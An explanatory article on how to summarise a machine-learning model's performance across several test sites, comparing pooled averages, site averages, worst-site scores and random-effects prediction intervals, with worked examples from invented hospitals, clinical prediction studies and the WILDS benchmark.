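# Pooled averages, worst-site scores and per-site distributions in multi-site tests of machine-learning models

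## What is being summarised when a model is tested at several sites?

Developers train a machine-learning model on data from particular places, and other places then want to use it. A hospital considering a program that warns of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) has usually supplied none of the data used to develop it. To learn how well a model works in different places, researchers test it at several sites and obtain one performance figure from each. Someone then has to summarise those figures before deciding whether to use the model at the next site. The same six figures can give a headline result of 0.90 or 0.70, depending on the summary chosen.

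A site is a source of data with its own distribution, meaning its own mix of cases, equipment and recording habits. It may be a hospital, a country or, in wildlife monitoring, a single camera. Machine-learning papers call it a domain. Researchers partly decide where one site ends and another begins. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a vendor of hospital record software, in four US health systems. The study treated six hospitals from one system, Emory Healthcare, as one site, so the single figure for Emory does not show any differences among them.

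### What one site's figure measures

Accuracy, the share of cases that the model classifies correctly, is the easiest measure to grasp. But for a model that outputs a probability, it also depends on the threshold above which a patient counts as high risk and on how common the disease is. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of the 894 women in the data, 434 (49%) had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and cleared 296 of the 460 benign ones, for an accuracy of 0.79. If it did exactly as well on each kind of tumour at a hospital where only 10% are malignant, accuracy would fall to about 0.67, because most cases would be benign tumours, on which it errs more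 often.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called AUC or the c-statistic) needs no threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91. AUROC depends only on the ranking, which is both a strength and a weakness. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold.

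Calibration is the match between predicted risks and observed rates. Among 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should turn out to have the disease. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. In these data, 23% more women had malignant tumours than ADNEX's probabilities implied. Calibration also tends to hold up less well than ranking in new settings, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023).

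The journal version of the ADNEX guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), includes AUROC and a calibration plot among the essential items to report, and criticises accuracy at most of the thresholds clinicians would use. The worked example below still uses accuracy because readers can check it by hand. Summarising over sites raises much the same problem for all three measures.

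### Sampling error and real differences between sites

Two quite different things make the figures vary from site to site. One is sampling error, the error that comes from testing a finite number of cases. The other is variation in true performance, the figure each site would show if the test there could run on indefinitely. Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, set this out in two layers:

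observed figure at site *i* = true performance at site *i* + sampling error at site *i*

true performance at site *i* = average over sites + that site's own deviation

Testing more patients at a site shrinks the sampling error there and does nothing to the site's own deviation. (The variance of those deviations is tau-squared, the quantity on which clinical statisticians build their reports.)

A 95% confidence interval around one site's figure roughly indicates how much sampling error the figure may contain. de Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, took a model that predicts recovery after a type of brain haemorrhage and refitted it 14 times, each time leaving out one trial or patient registry and testing on it. In a Leeds cohort of 117 patients the AUROC was 0.66, with an interval from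 0.52 to 0.79. In a trial with 2,143 patients it was 0.68, with an interval from 0.65 to 0.71. The two estimates are nearly equal, but the Leeds interval is compatible with both an almost useless model and a fairly good one. Chance does not explain the difference between two other cohorts in the study, which had AUROCs of 0.52 (0.45 to 0.59) and 0.84 (0.82 to 0.86).

When a model is tested at many sites, a plot can show the effect of site size. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) plots the AUROC of QRISK2, a British score for the risk of heart disease and stroke, at 364 general practices. The points form a funnel, with small practices scattered widely and large ones bunched together. Some of the lowest AUROCs in a plot like this will be due in large part to chance.

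In the sepsis study, by contrast, sampling error explains very little of the gap between the lowest and highest AUROCs. The four health systems each recorded between 32,642 and 103,818 patient encounters, and their AUROCs were 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, with no interval wider than 0.02. The sites differed this much even though each had tuned the model on its own past patients before switching it on.

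Van Calster and colleagues (2023) give three reasons why true performance might differ between sites: patients differ, measurements differ, and both change over time. AUROC can be lower at a site where patients are more alike, without any fault in the model, because similar patients are harder to rank. Differences in measurement can be a more serious problem. The paper cites a deep-learning model for hip fracture that had an AUROC of 0.78 on its test images. When its investigators compared fracture and non-fracture cases matched on patient traits and on hospital details such as the scanner model, the AUROC fell to 0.52. Much of the model's apparent skill had come from patient traits and how the hospital handled patients, which may be different at a new hospital.

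### Six invented hospitals

Suppose researchers test one model at six hospitals. The last column gives the usual approximate 95% confidence interval for each hospital's accuracy.

| Hospital | Patients | Correct | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 3,680 | 0.92 | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| B | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.88 to 0.92 |
| C | 500 | 440 | 0.88 | 0.85 to 0.91 |
| D | 400 | 344 | 0.86 | 0.83 to 0.89 |
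| E | 200 | 168 | 0.84 | 0.79 to 0.89 |
| F | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.79 |

The pooled average is the model's accuracy across all patients, 5,602 correct out of 6,200, or 0.904. It is the probability that the model is right about a patient picked at random from the whole test. Hospital A supplies 65% of those patients, so the pooled average is close to the accuracy at Hospital A alone.

The site average is the plain mean of the six accuracies, 0.850. It is the probability that the model is right for a patient picked at random from a hospital picked at random. Hospital F has 1/6 of the weight in this average, compared with 1/62 in the pooled average.

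The median is 0.87, halfway between C and D. Three hospitals score above it and three below, but it does not show how far below. The worst-site score (called worst-domain or worst-group accuracy in machine-learning papers) is F's 0.70.

All of these figures are calculated correctly, but none can replace the others. If the model had been right about only 50 of F's 100 patients, the pooled average would have fallen from 0.904 to 0.900 and the median would have stayed the same. The site average would have fallen to 0.817 and the worst-site score to 0.50.

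The worst-site score is also the least precise of the four, because it is based on only 100 patients. The true accuracy at F could plausibly be from about 0.61 to 0.79. Even the top of that range is well below 0.84, the next-lowest score, so accuracy probably is lower at F, though how much lower is unclear. The difference between D and E, by contrast, could easily be due to chance.

### What counts as failure

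Deployment failure means that a model's true performance at a new site is below a minimum acceptable level fixed in advance. The definition refers to true performance because the result of a small test can fall below the level by chance. The level is fixed in advance because a team that has already seen the results can nearly always find one that the model meets. Snell, Hua and colleagues (2016) use a definition of this kind in *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance*. They count performance in a new population as good if the AUROC is at least 0.7 and the calibration slope is between 0.9 and 1.1 (a slope of 1 means that predictions are neither too extreme nor too close to the average), and they recommend writing such criteria into a published protocol.

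Statistics alone cannot determine what the level should be. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that an AUROC of 0.8 may count as high where strong predictors exist, and 0.6 where prediction is difficult. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) say more bluntly that targets such as 0.7 or 0.8 lack a scientific basis when used to declare a model validated. The level has to come from the decision at hand: the consequences of a missed case, the consequences of a false alarm, and what the hospital would do without the model.

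Suppose the minimum acceptable accuracy at each of the six hospitals is 0.80. *RISED* (2026), a framework for checking healthcare AI before deployment, has a sensible rule for applying such a threshold. A model passes only if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side, and the verdict is "inconclusive" if the interval straddles the threshold. By that rule the model passes at A, B, C and D and fails at F. The verdict at E is inconclusive because, although the model's measured accuracy there is 0.84, 200 patients are too few to rule out a true accuracy just under 0.80.

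### Three uses of a summary

A reader of multi-site results may want to know what performance to expect at the next site, how likely the model is to fail there, or which of two models to prefer.

An average is the natural estimate of the expected level, but which average to use depends on what the next site is like. If hospital G comes from the same population as A to F, 0.85 is a reasonable first guess. The pooled 0.904 is a better guess only if there is reason to think G resembles the big hospitals.

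The chance of failure depends on the spread, which an average does not show. One of the six hospitals fell below 0.80, which suggests a risk that is not negligible, but six sites are far too few to say whether it is 5% or 30%. The shortfall can also be large. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) reports a case in which results carried over from earlier institutions would have put a model's agreement with the reference labels at 97.0%, when the true figure at the receiving institution was 60.2%. This is a single contrast from a study of three institutions, so it doesn't show how often such shortfalls occur.

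The summaries can also disagree about which of two models is better. Suppose a rival model scores 0.90 at A, B and C, 0.88 at D, 0.86 at E and 0.82 at F. Its pooled average is 0.896, which is lower than the original model's because the original classifies 46 more patients correctly. But the rival has the higher site average, 0.877 to 0.850, and scores above 0.80 at every site. Three quarters of its lead on the site average comes from the 100 patients at F, so a cautious buyer would want more data from there. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) derives the same kind of reversal algebraically for another performance measure, and reports that comparisons based on only 25 test cases per cell often get the direction of the difference wrong.

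Two methods can also have similar average performance but very different chances of performing well in a new place. Snell and colleagues compared ways of applying a breast cancer model in a new country. One readjusted the model's baseline risk to local data, and another used an average baseline from the countries already studied. Mean AUROC was 0.71 for both, and the mean calibration slopes were 1.003 and 0.994. The estimated probability of good performance in a new country, by the criteria above, was 0.67 with the local adjustment and 0.22 with the average baseline.

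Clinical statistics and machine learning tend to summarise multi-site tests differently. Clinical guidance recommends reporting the average together with the variation between sites, often as a prediction interval for a new site. Practice lags behind this guidance. Riley and colleagues noted in 2016 that the developers of QRISK2 had checked it on 176 further practices but reported only the combined result. In machine learning, *WILDS*, a benchmark collection by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), typically scores a model by its average error when the test sites are new to it, and by its result at the worst site when it has already seen them all in training.

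## How does clinical statistics report variation between hospitals?

Clinical statisticians use a method borrowed from meta-analysis, which combines the results of several trials of one treatment. They treat each hospital as a trial and the model's performance there as the treatment effect. They then estimate the average performance across hospitals and how much true performance varies around that average. From these estimates, they calculate a range for the model's true performance at an untested hospital.

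### The random-effects model

The random-effects model starts from the split between true performance and sampling error, and gives each part a distribution. Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2018), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, write it in two lines, for sites numbered *k* = 1 to K:

observed performance at site *k* = θₖ + εₖ, where εₖ is normal with mean 0 and variance σₖ²

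θₖ = μ + uₖ, where uₖ is normal with mean 0 and variance τ²

Here θₖ is the true performance at site *k*, and μ (mu) is the average true performance over the population of sites. Analysts calculate the sampling variance σₖ² for each site and treat it as known. Tau (τ) is the standard deviation of true performance between sites, and τ² is the variance. Analysts cannot observe mu or tau, so they must estimate both from the K observed figures.

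A fixed-effect analysis usually assumes that τ is zero, meaning that the model works equally well at every site and all observed differences between sites are due to chance. Under that assumption, the most precise average weights each site by 1/σₖ², so large sites get the most weight. The random-effects average weights each site by 1/(σₖ² + τ²), so the weights are nearly equal when τ is large compared with the sampling errors.

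The choice of weighting changes the average for the six invented hospitals. Fixed-effect weighting gives Hospital A 55% of the weight and Hospital F 4%, for an average accuracy of 0.90, close to the pooled average. Random-effects weighting, with a standard estimate of tau, gives A 18% and F 15%, and the average falls to about 0.865, much nearer to the site average of 0.85. A small study adds little to an estimate of one common effect, but random-effects weighting gives it more weight because it is more informative about how effects are distributed (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026, *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook, the standard manual for systematic reviews in medicine).

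The assumption that true performance is normally distributed across hospitals is a convention. Deeks and colleagues concede that it is difficult to establish whether any particular distribution is right, and with six hospitals it is nearly impossible.

### Estimating tau by hand

A normal distribution fitted to raw accuracies can extend above 1, the highest possible accuracy. In the calculation below, for example, using raw accuracies would give a range of 0.62 to 1.08 for a new hospital. Statisticians usually avoid this by converting accuracies to logits, the natural logarithms of the odds. An accuracy of 0.90 means nine right answers for each wrong one, so its logit is the natural logarithm of 9, or 2.197. Logits can take any value, and converting them back always gives a number between 0 and 1.

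The sampling variance of a logit is approximately 1/(*n* × accuracy × (1 − accuracy)), where *n* is the number of patients.

| Hospital | Patients | Accuracy | Logit | Sampling variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 0.92 | 2.442 | 0.003 |
| B | 1,000 | 0.90 | 2.197 | 0.011 |
| C | 500 | 0.88 | 1.992 | 0.019 |
| D | 400 | 0.86 | 1.815 | 0.021 |
| E | 200 | 0.84 | 1.658 | 0.037 |
| F | 100 | 0.70 | 0.847 | 0.048 |

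The plain mean of the six logits is 1.825, which converts back to an accuracy of 0.86. (This is slightly above the site average of 0.85 because the conversion is curved. Under the model, 0.86 is the accuracy of the median hospital.)

The variance of the six logits is 0.306, of which sampling error contributes an average of 0.023 across the six hospitals. Subtracting it leaves a tau-squared of 0.283, so tau is 0.53. This is a moment estimate, which matches the observed variance to the variance the model implies. One tau either side of the mean corresponds to accuracies of 0.78 and 0.91, and if the normal model holds, about two thirds of hospitals have accuracies in that range.

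Sampling error accounts for only a small part of the variation here, even though F's figure is imprecise. If the six hospitals had tested 20 patients each, it could have accounted for most of the variation.

### I-squared and the size of the differences

Many papers report I-squared (I²) in place of tau, or next to it. I² is the share of the variation in the observed figures that comes from real differences between sites:

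I² = τ² / (τ² + typical sampling variance)

For the six hospitals this is 0.283/0.306, or 92%. In their rough guide for treatment trials, Deeks and colleagues class values from 75% to 100% as considerable heterogeneity, but they warn that such thresholds can mislead.

But I² depends on how many patients each site tested. If the true spread between the hospitals stayed at a tau of 0.53 but every hospital had a tenth as many patients, the typical sampling variance would be ten times larger and I² would be about 55%. With ten times as many patients, I² would be about 99%. The hospitals would differ by the same amount in all these cases, and a new hospital would face the same risk.

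I² can also be high when hospitals differ too little to matter to someone choosing a model. If true accuracy varied around 0.90 with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and every hospital tested 100,000 patients, I² would be about 97%. This problem matters more for prediction models than for drug trials, because tests on electronic health records can include very large numbers of patients. Riley and colleagues warn that I² can mislead when samples are large, and recommend describing the spread with a prediction interval.

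### From tau to a prediction interval

The 95% prediction interval is a range for the true performance at a new site that is similar to the tested ones:

average ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and *t* is a multiplier somewhat above the usual 1.96, because tau is itself an estimate. The interval accounts for both the real differences between sites (tau-squared) and the uncertainty in the average (SE²).

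The confidence interval for the average is the average ± *t* × SE, without the tau-squared term that the prediction interval includes. Adding sites brings SE towards zero, so the confidence interval keeps narrowing, but the prediction interval can't become narrower than the spread between sites. Deeks and colleagues complain that people often quote the average and its confidence interval as though they were a sufficient summary, and that many readers mistake the confidence interval for the range of effects.

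For the six hospitals, SE is √(0.306/6), or 0.226, and the square root in the formula is √(0.283 + 0.051), or 0.578. The multiplier comes from a *t* distribution, whose shape depends on a number called the degrees of freedom. The original formula, by Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, uses K − 2 degrees of freedom, which gives a multiplier of 2.776 for six hospitals, but the current Cochrane chapter uses K − 1, which gives 2.571.

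With K − 2, the interval on the logit scale is 1.825 ± 1.605, or 0.220 to 3.430, which converts to an accuracy of 0.55 to 0.97. With K − 1, the accuracy interval is 0.58 to 0.96. The 95% confidence interval for the average is narrower, at 0.78 to 0.92. Someone who took it for the range of likely results at a new hospital would be badly overconfident.

The model also gives a probability of deployment failure. Suppose again that the minimum acceptable accuracy is 0.80, whose logit is 1.386. That is 0.439 below the average, or 0.76 times the 0.578 calculated above. The *t* distribution puts about 24% of its probability below that point, with either choice of degrees of freedom. If mu and tau were known to be exactly 1.825 and 0.53, the figure would be about 20%. The extra four percentage points come from having tested only six hospitals. (The same distribution supplies one-sided bounds and quantiles,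 which suit a buyer who worries only about poor performance.)

These figures are for true performance. If the new hospital ran a trial on 200 patients, sampling error would widen the range for measured accuracy to about 0.53 to 0.97.

### How well six hospitals determine the interval

An interval from 0.55 to 0.97 is wide, and several defensible calculations give different limits from the same data.

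| Calculation | Tau | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Moment estimate above, K − 2 | 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.97 |
| Moment estimate above, K − 1 | 0.53 | 0.58 to 0.96 |
| Moment estimate above, multiplier of 1.96 | 0.53 | 0.67 to 0.95 |
| DerSimonian–Laird estimate, K − 2 | 0.44 | 0.63 to 0.96 |
| Moment estimate without Hospital F, K − 2 | 0.28 | 0.74 to 0.95 |

The table includes the multiplier of 1.96 because software can apply it without the user noticing. RevMan, Cochrane's program for meta-analysis, uses it for the prediction interval whenever the user keeps the default method for the confidence interval, but prompts users to switch when it finds real variation among three or more studies. A paper that gives a prediction interval should therefore also state the method.

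The DerSimonian–Laird estimate is the long-established alternative to the simple subtraction used above. It is based on Q, the sum of the logits' squared distances from the fixed-effect average, each weighted by 1/σₖ². If chance were the only source of variation, Q would be about K − 1, or 5. For the six hospitals it is 73. Dividing the excess of 68 by a factor that depends on the weights (here 344) gives a tau-squared of 0.198. With this estimate, the probability of falling below 0.80 drops from 24% to 19%. Deeks and colleagues report that other estimators perform better in simulations. RevMan now defaults to one of these, restricted maximum likelihood, which gives a tau of 0.52 for these hospitals.

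Hospital F affects tau more than any of these technical choices. Removing its 100 patients cuts tau almost by half. The formula can't be used to tell whether F is an ordinary member of the population or an anomaly, so that has to be judged from information about F itself.

For these data, the Q-profile method gives a confidence interval for tau of about 0.30 to 1.35. If tau were 0.30, 95% of hospitals would have accuracies between 0.78 and 0.92, but if it were 1.35, the range would be 0.31 to 0.99. Data from six hospitals are enough to establish that performance varies, but they give a very imprecise estimate of how much.

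Deeks and colleagues encourage prediction intervals when there are about five or more studies and results do not depend clearly on study size. The six hospitals only just meet the first condition and fail the second, because accuracy falls steadily from the largest hospital to the smallest. If that pattern were real, the model would probably do better at a large new hospital than the interval suggests, and worse at a small one. An analyst could try to model the relationship between accuracy and size directly, but Deeks and colleagues advise against such regressions with fewer than ten studies.

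The interval also tends to be too narrow when there are few studies. In *pimeta*, Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2021) review earlier simulations and report that the K − 2 formula was accurate only with more than 25 studies and at least moderate heterogeneity. Their alternative draws many values of tau-squared from a distribution that reflects the uncertainty in its estimate, simulates a new site for each value, and takes the middle 95% of the results. In their simulations, this method was accurate with as few as three studies. The sites in those simulations followed the normal model, however, so the result does not show whether such intervals would cover the next real hospital.

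Deeks and colleagues are cautious about the word "prediction". They consider the interval more useful for summarizing the spread among the studies already analyzed than for forecasting the result of a new one.

### One model tested in many places

Riley and colleagues gave two early demonstrations in their 2016 article. In one, researchers had built a model to diagnose deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg, and tested it in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. The measure of calibration was the number of cases the model predicted divided by the number that occurred, so the ideal value is 1. The average across studies was 1.02 (confidence interval 0.79 to 1.32). On that evidence, the model looks very well calibrated.

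The 95% prediction interval ran from 0.38 to 2.72. At the two ends of this range, the model would predict 38 and 272 cases for every 100 that occurred. In the average, overprediction at some hospitals had cancelled underprediction at others. I² was 97%, the same as in the invented example above, where hospitals differed only trivially.

The model's ability to separate patients with and without a clot also varied, with a prediction interval for AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73. Riley and colleagues described this ability as often only moderate. They concluded that the model was inadequate and needed recalibration or further predictors.

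A likely reason calibration varies so widely is that the share of patients with the disease differs from place to place, which can make a model's probabilities systematically too high or too low. Riley and colleagues describe a similar problem with the Wells score, an older rule for the same disease. In the hospital outpatient clinics where researchers developed the score, 3% of patients classed as low risk had a thrombosis. In primary care 12% did, too many for doctors to rule out a clot safely.

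The other demonstration used QRISK2, the British heart disease and stroke score, at 364 general practices. The average AUROC was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.826 to 0.833. The prediction interval for a new practice was 0.76 to 0.88, about 17 times as wide. With so many practices, the average is known precisely, so nearly all of that width comes from real variation between practices.

This variation may be acceptable, depending on the minimum AUROC a health service requires. A service that required 0.70 could find the interval reassuring, since even its lower end is well above that. If a service required 0.80, some practices would probably fall short, and the average alone would hide this. In both cases the interval is more useful than the I² of 80.9%, which can't be compared with a minimum AUROC.

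### Thirty-four sepsis models

A meta-analysis by Lee, Won and colleagues (2026) has a much wider prediction interval but is harder to interpret. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* combined 34 reports of machine-learning models that predict sepsis, using the logit scale to keep every result between 0 and 1. The average AUROC was 0.913 (confidence interval 0.887 to 0.933), and the 95% prediction interval ran from 0.660 to 0.983. Tau-squared was 0.665 and I² was 99.98%.

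These numbers are related in the same way as those for the six hospitals. On the logit scale, the average is 2.35, the confidence interval extends about 0.29 either side of it, and the prediction interval extends about 1.68, nearly six times as far. With 34 reports, K − 1 and K − 2 give almost identical multipliers, 2.03 and 2.04. The I² means that sampling error accounts for roughly one part in 5,000 of the variation, which is unsurprising when the largest report covers more than 2.7 million patients. I² does not measure how far apart the models are.

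The 34 reports used to calculate the range of 0.660 to 0.983 evaluated different sepsis models, built with methods from logistic regression to gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees). Some covered intensive care, others emergency departments or general wards. One model predicted sepsis an hour ahead and others up to 48 hours ahead. Tau here therefore mixes differences between hospitals with differences between models and task definitions, so the range does not show how much one model's results would vary between hospitals.

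Three of the reports used data from the PhysioNet 2019 Challenge, a public competition, and the review lists 40,336 patients for each. Their AUROCs were 0.892, 0.952 and 0.980. On the logit scale, the lowest and highest are 1.78 apart, more than twice the tau for the whole meta-analysis. The models, data preparation and testing procedures are more likely causes of that gap than differences between hospitals, which can hardly explain it.

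The reports probably also overstate how well a model would perform at a new hospital. Lee and colleagues classed 25 of the 34 as retrospective development or internal validation, so most of the AUROCs came from the kind of data used to build the model. Where a report presented several models, Lee and colleagues took either the best-performing clinically relevant one or the one its authors had named as primary. Both practices tend to raise the average. Their effect on the spread is less clear, because the AUROC of a single fixed model might vary more or less across 34 new hospitals than these 34 results do.

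Lee and colleagues checked whether repeated use of public datasets had distorted the result. Keeping one report per shared dataset left 22 reports, with an average of 0.923 and a prediction interval from 0.683 to 0.985. They also grouped models by how far ahead they predicted. The eight that predicted up to four hours ahead had a prediction interval from 0.629 to 0.977, so this restriction did not narrow the range either, although with only eight studies, part of the width comes from uncertainty about tau.

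The meta-analysis is good evidence that a published sepsis model picked more or less at random could be excellent or mediocre. A hospital that has already chosen a model needs evidence closer to the QRISK2 analysis, which examined one fixed model across many sites.

### What guidelines ask for and what papers contain

Readers can calculate a prediction interval only if a paper reports results by site. The main reporting guideline for prediction models, the TRIPOD statement of 2015, did not cover the problems specific to data from several sites. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023) introduced a separate checklist for such data, TRIPOD-Cluster, in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*. A cluster is any group whose members tend to resemble each other, such as the patients of one hospital, region or study. While drafting the checklist,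 the team surveyed 77 statisticians, epidemiologists, doctors and journal editors in two rounds.

Four of the items concern variation in performance. Authors should describe how they handled and quantified differences between clusters, and report what they found. They should give performance measures with uncertainty intervals, both overall and for each cluster, and consider the variation when they interpret their main results. A longer guide to the checklist, also titled *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, adds that abstracts should include information about variation in performance across clusters. This is useful because many readers see only the abstract.

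The item on results for each cluster is probably the most valuable, because a reader who has each hospital's figure and its uncertainty can estimate tau and a prediction interval even if the paper doesn't report them. All the calculations for the six hospitals used only those figures and their uncertainties.

The checklist does not require a prediction interval or any other particular statistic. Debray and colleagues say they do not mean to prescribe how researchers conduct their studies, and a paper could satisfy the checklist's items by quantifying the variation with I² alone. Even the guide's examples of good abstracts do not include prediction intervals. One gives the median AUROC of a lung disease score over 24 cohorts as 0.679, with quartiles of 0.655 and 0.733. The other gives the AUROC of a kidney disease model as 0.71 overall and between 0.70 and 0.75 in ten countries. Both are much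 better than an average alone, but neither separates real differences from sampling error.

Practice before the checklist was poor. In *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* (2019), Wynants, Kent and colleagues drew 50 papers at random from a registry of prediction models for cardiovascular disease. The papers were published between 2000 and March 2015, and each used data from between 2 and 5,473 centres, with a median of 10.

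Wynants and colleagues reviewed 50 papers and found that 39 ignored, in their statistical analysis, that patients came from different centres. Only 9 gave the sample size at each centre, which a reader needs to judge how much of a centre's result might be due to chance. One paper used leave-one-centre-out testing, the procedure best suited to measuring how a model performs at a centre it has not seen, but it left out whole studies rather than single centres. They did not count how many papers reported performance by centre.

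Twenty-three papers did not describe the kind of centre that supplied the data. This makes it hard to judge where a prediction interval applies, because the interval holds only for new sites that resemble the tested ones (the assumption of exchangeability). Of the 27 papers that did describe their settings, 13 used only academic or specialist hospitals.

To illustrate the danger, Wynants and colleagues built a simple ovarian cancer model from the records of specialist cancer centres, where 43% of patients had a malignant tumour. The model was well calibrated in separate data from specialist centres. In data representing general hospitals, where 17% of patients had a malignant tumour, it predicted 3,126 cancers when there were 1,629. A prediction interval calculated only from specialist centres would not have shown this overestimate, however many centres took part.

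## What do machine-learning shift benchmarks report?

Machine-learning researchers compare methods on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of data with an agreed way of scoring. Some benchmarks test models at sites that supplied no training data, much as a clinical study tests a model at new hospitals. Benchmarks usually give each method a single score, with a margin of error for chance variation between training runs but no measure of the spread between sites. This is probably because their users mostly want to know which training method is better, whereas a hospital wants to know how one finished model will perform on its own patients.

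### How WILDS divides its data

Koh and colleagues treat the data in WILDS as a mixture of sites. Each site *d* has its own distribution P_d, and the training and test data are weighted sums of these distributions:

training distribution = sum over sites of (training weight of *d*) × P_d

test distribution = sum over sites of (test weight of *d*) × P_d

A site's weight is its share of the cases. The distributions P_d stay fixed and only the weights change, so a site new to the model had a training weight of zero.

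In domain generalization, the first of the two settings, the training and test sites do not overlap. For example, a model might be trained to recognise animals in photos from one set of camera traps and then tested on photos from others. The usual aim is a low average error over the test data. That average depends on how much weight each test site gets, which often reflects little more than the number of cases the site supplied.

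In the other setting, subpopulation shift, every test site also supplied training data, but the sites' proportions differ between training and testing. The usual aim is to keep the error at the worst site low. This aim makes sense because a weighted average can never fall below its lowest component. If the true accuracies at the six invented hospitals were those in the table, accuracy on any mixture of their patients would be at least 0.70. This guarantee does not extend to a seventh hospital, because its patients are not a mixture of those at the first six.

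Some datasets combine the settings. In FMoW, a collection of satellite images, the test images come from later years than the training images but from the same five regions of the world.

### Ten datasets and their headline metrics

The table lists each dataset's headline metric and the score of a model trained in the standard way, by minimising the average error over all training cases. The comparison score is meant to show how well the model could do without the shift. Scores are percentages except for PovertyMap, which uses a correlation.

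| Dataset | Task | Sites | Headline metric | Comparison score | Headline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Identify animals in photos | Camera traps | Macro F1 over species | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Find tumour in tissue images | Hospitals | Average accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1 | Identify the genetic treatment of cells | Experimental batches | Average accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
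| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict the activity of molecules | Families of similar molecules | Average precision, averaged over 128 lab tests | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| GlobalWheat | Find wheat heads in field photos | Photo sessions | Mean of the sessions' accuracies | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Demographic groups mentioned | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| FMoW | Classify land use from satellites | Years and world regions | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 |
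| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellites | Countries, urban and rural | Lower of the urban and rural correlations | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon | Predict star ratings from reviews | Reviewers | 10th percentile of reviewers' accuracies | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Py150 | Complete computer code | Code repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

Five of the ten headline metrics, those for iWildCam, Camelyon17, RxRx1, OGB-MolPCBA and Py150, pool the test cases without regard to site. GlobalWheat uses an average over sites, and Amazon uses a quantile. CivilComments and FMoW use a worst-site score. PovertyMap uses the lower of the scores for two types of area, so a single country with very poor results could go unnoticed. None of the ten is a measure of spread, such as tau, or a prediction interval.

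Most of these choices follow from the applications. iWildCam uses macro F1, which gives each species equal weight, because rare and endangered species are the most important to monitor. Py150 counts only class and method names because programmers ask for those completions most often. For PovertyMap, earlier work had found that much of a model's apparent skill came from distinguishing urban from rural areas, so Koh and colleagues measure the correlation within each. FMoW uses a worst-region score because the aim is a model that works outside the regions with the most data.

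Other reasons have to do with the data. Camelyon17 contains equal numbers of tumour and normal images, so plain accuracy is a reasonable measure. RxRx1 covers four types of human cell, and models do worse on the rarest. Koh and colleagues considered scoring the worst cell type but decided that it had too little training data for the problem to be tractable. For GlobalWheat, they average over sessions because some sessions have many more images than others, and they don't use the worst session's score because some images are intrinsically harder.

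For CivilComments, Koh and colleagues split each of the eight demographic groups into toxic and non-toxic comments and take the lowest of the 16 accuracies. They do this because a model could be equally accurate on comments that mention two religions while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing toxic comments about the other.

These are sensible reasons, but they have little to do with predicting performance at the next site. In FMoW, for example, the worst-region score on test images from the training period did not predict a later drop in accuracy for Africa. The worst region's accuracy on those images was 58.3%, and Africa, at 69.1%, was one of the two best regions. On images from 2016 onwards, accuracy for Africa fell to 32.3%, while the other four regions were between 55% and 60%.

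The gap between the last two columns also needs care, because the comparison figure is not the same kind for every dataset. For Amazon and CivilComments it is the average over the same test data, so Amazon's gap of 18.1 points is the difference between an average reviewer and one at the 10th percentile. Moving to new reviewers lowers accuracy much less. The 10th percentile was 57.3% for reviewers in the training data and 53.8% for new ones.

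### What the per-site results look like

Training a neural network twice with the same method and data produces different models, because the starting values and the order of the training cases are random. Koh and colleagues usually train each model at least three times and report the standard deviation over these runs in brackets after the score.

The result for GlobalWheat is 49.6 (1.9). An appendix lists the accuracy for each of the 21 test sessions. These accuracies range from 16.0% to 77.1%, with a standard deviation of 16.8 points, about nine times the figure in brackets. A reader used to clinical papers could easily mistake the 1.9 for a measure of how much accuracy varies from place to place.

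Sampling error explains some of that spread, since one session had only seven test images in this comparison, but it does not explain most of it. The two lowest accuracies, 16.0% and 17.9%, come from sessions with 53 and 72 images, both in Maricopa in the United States. The 21 sessions are also not independent draws, since these two share a location, five research institutions supplied all 21, and one Australian university supplied 11. A prediction interval that treated the sessions as independent could be much too narrow for a session run by a sixth institution.

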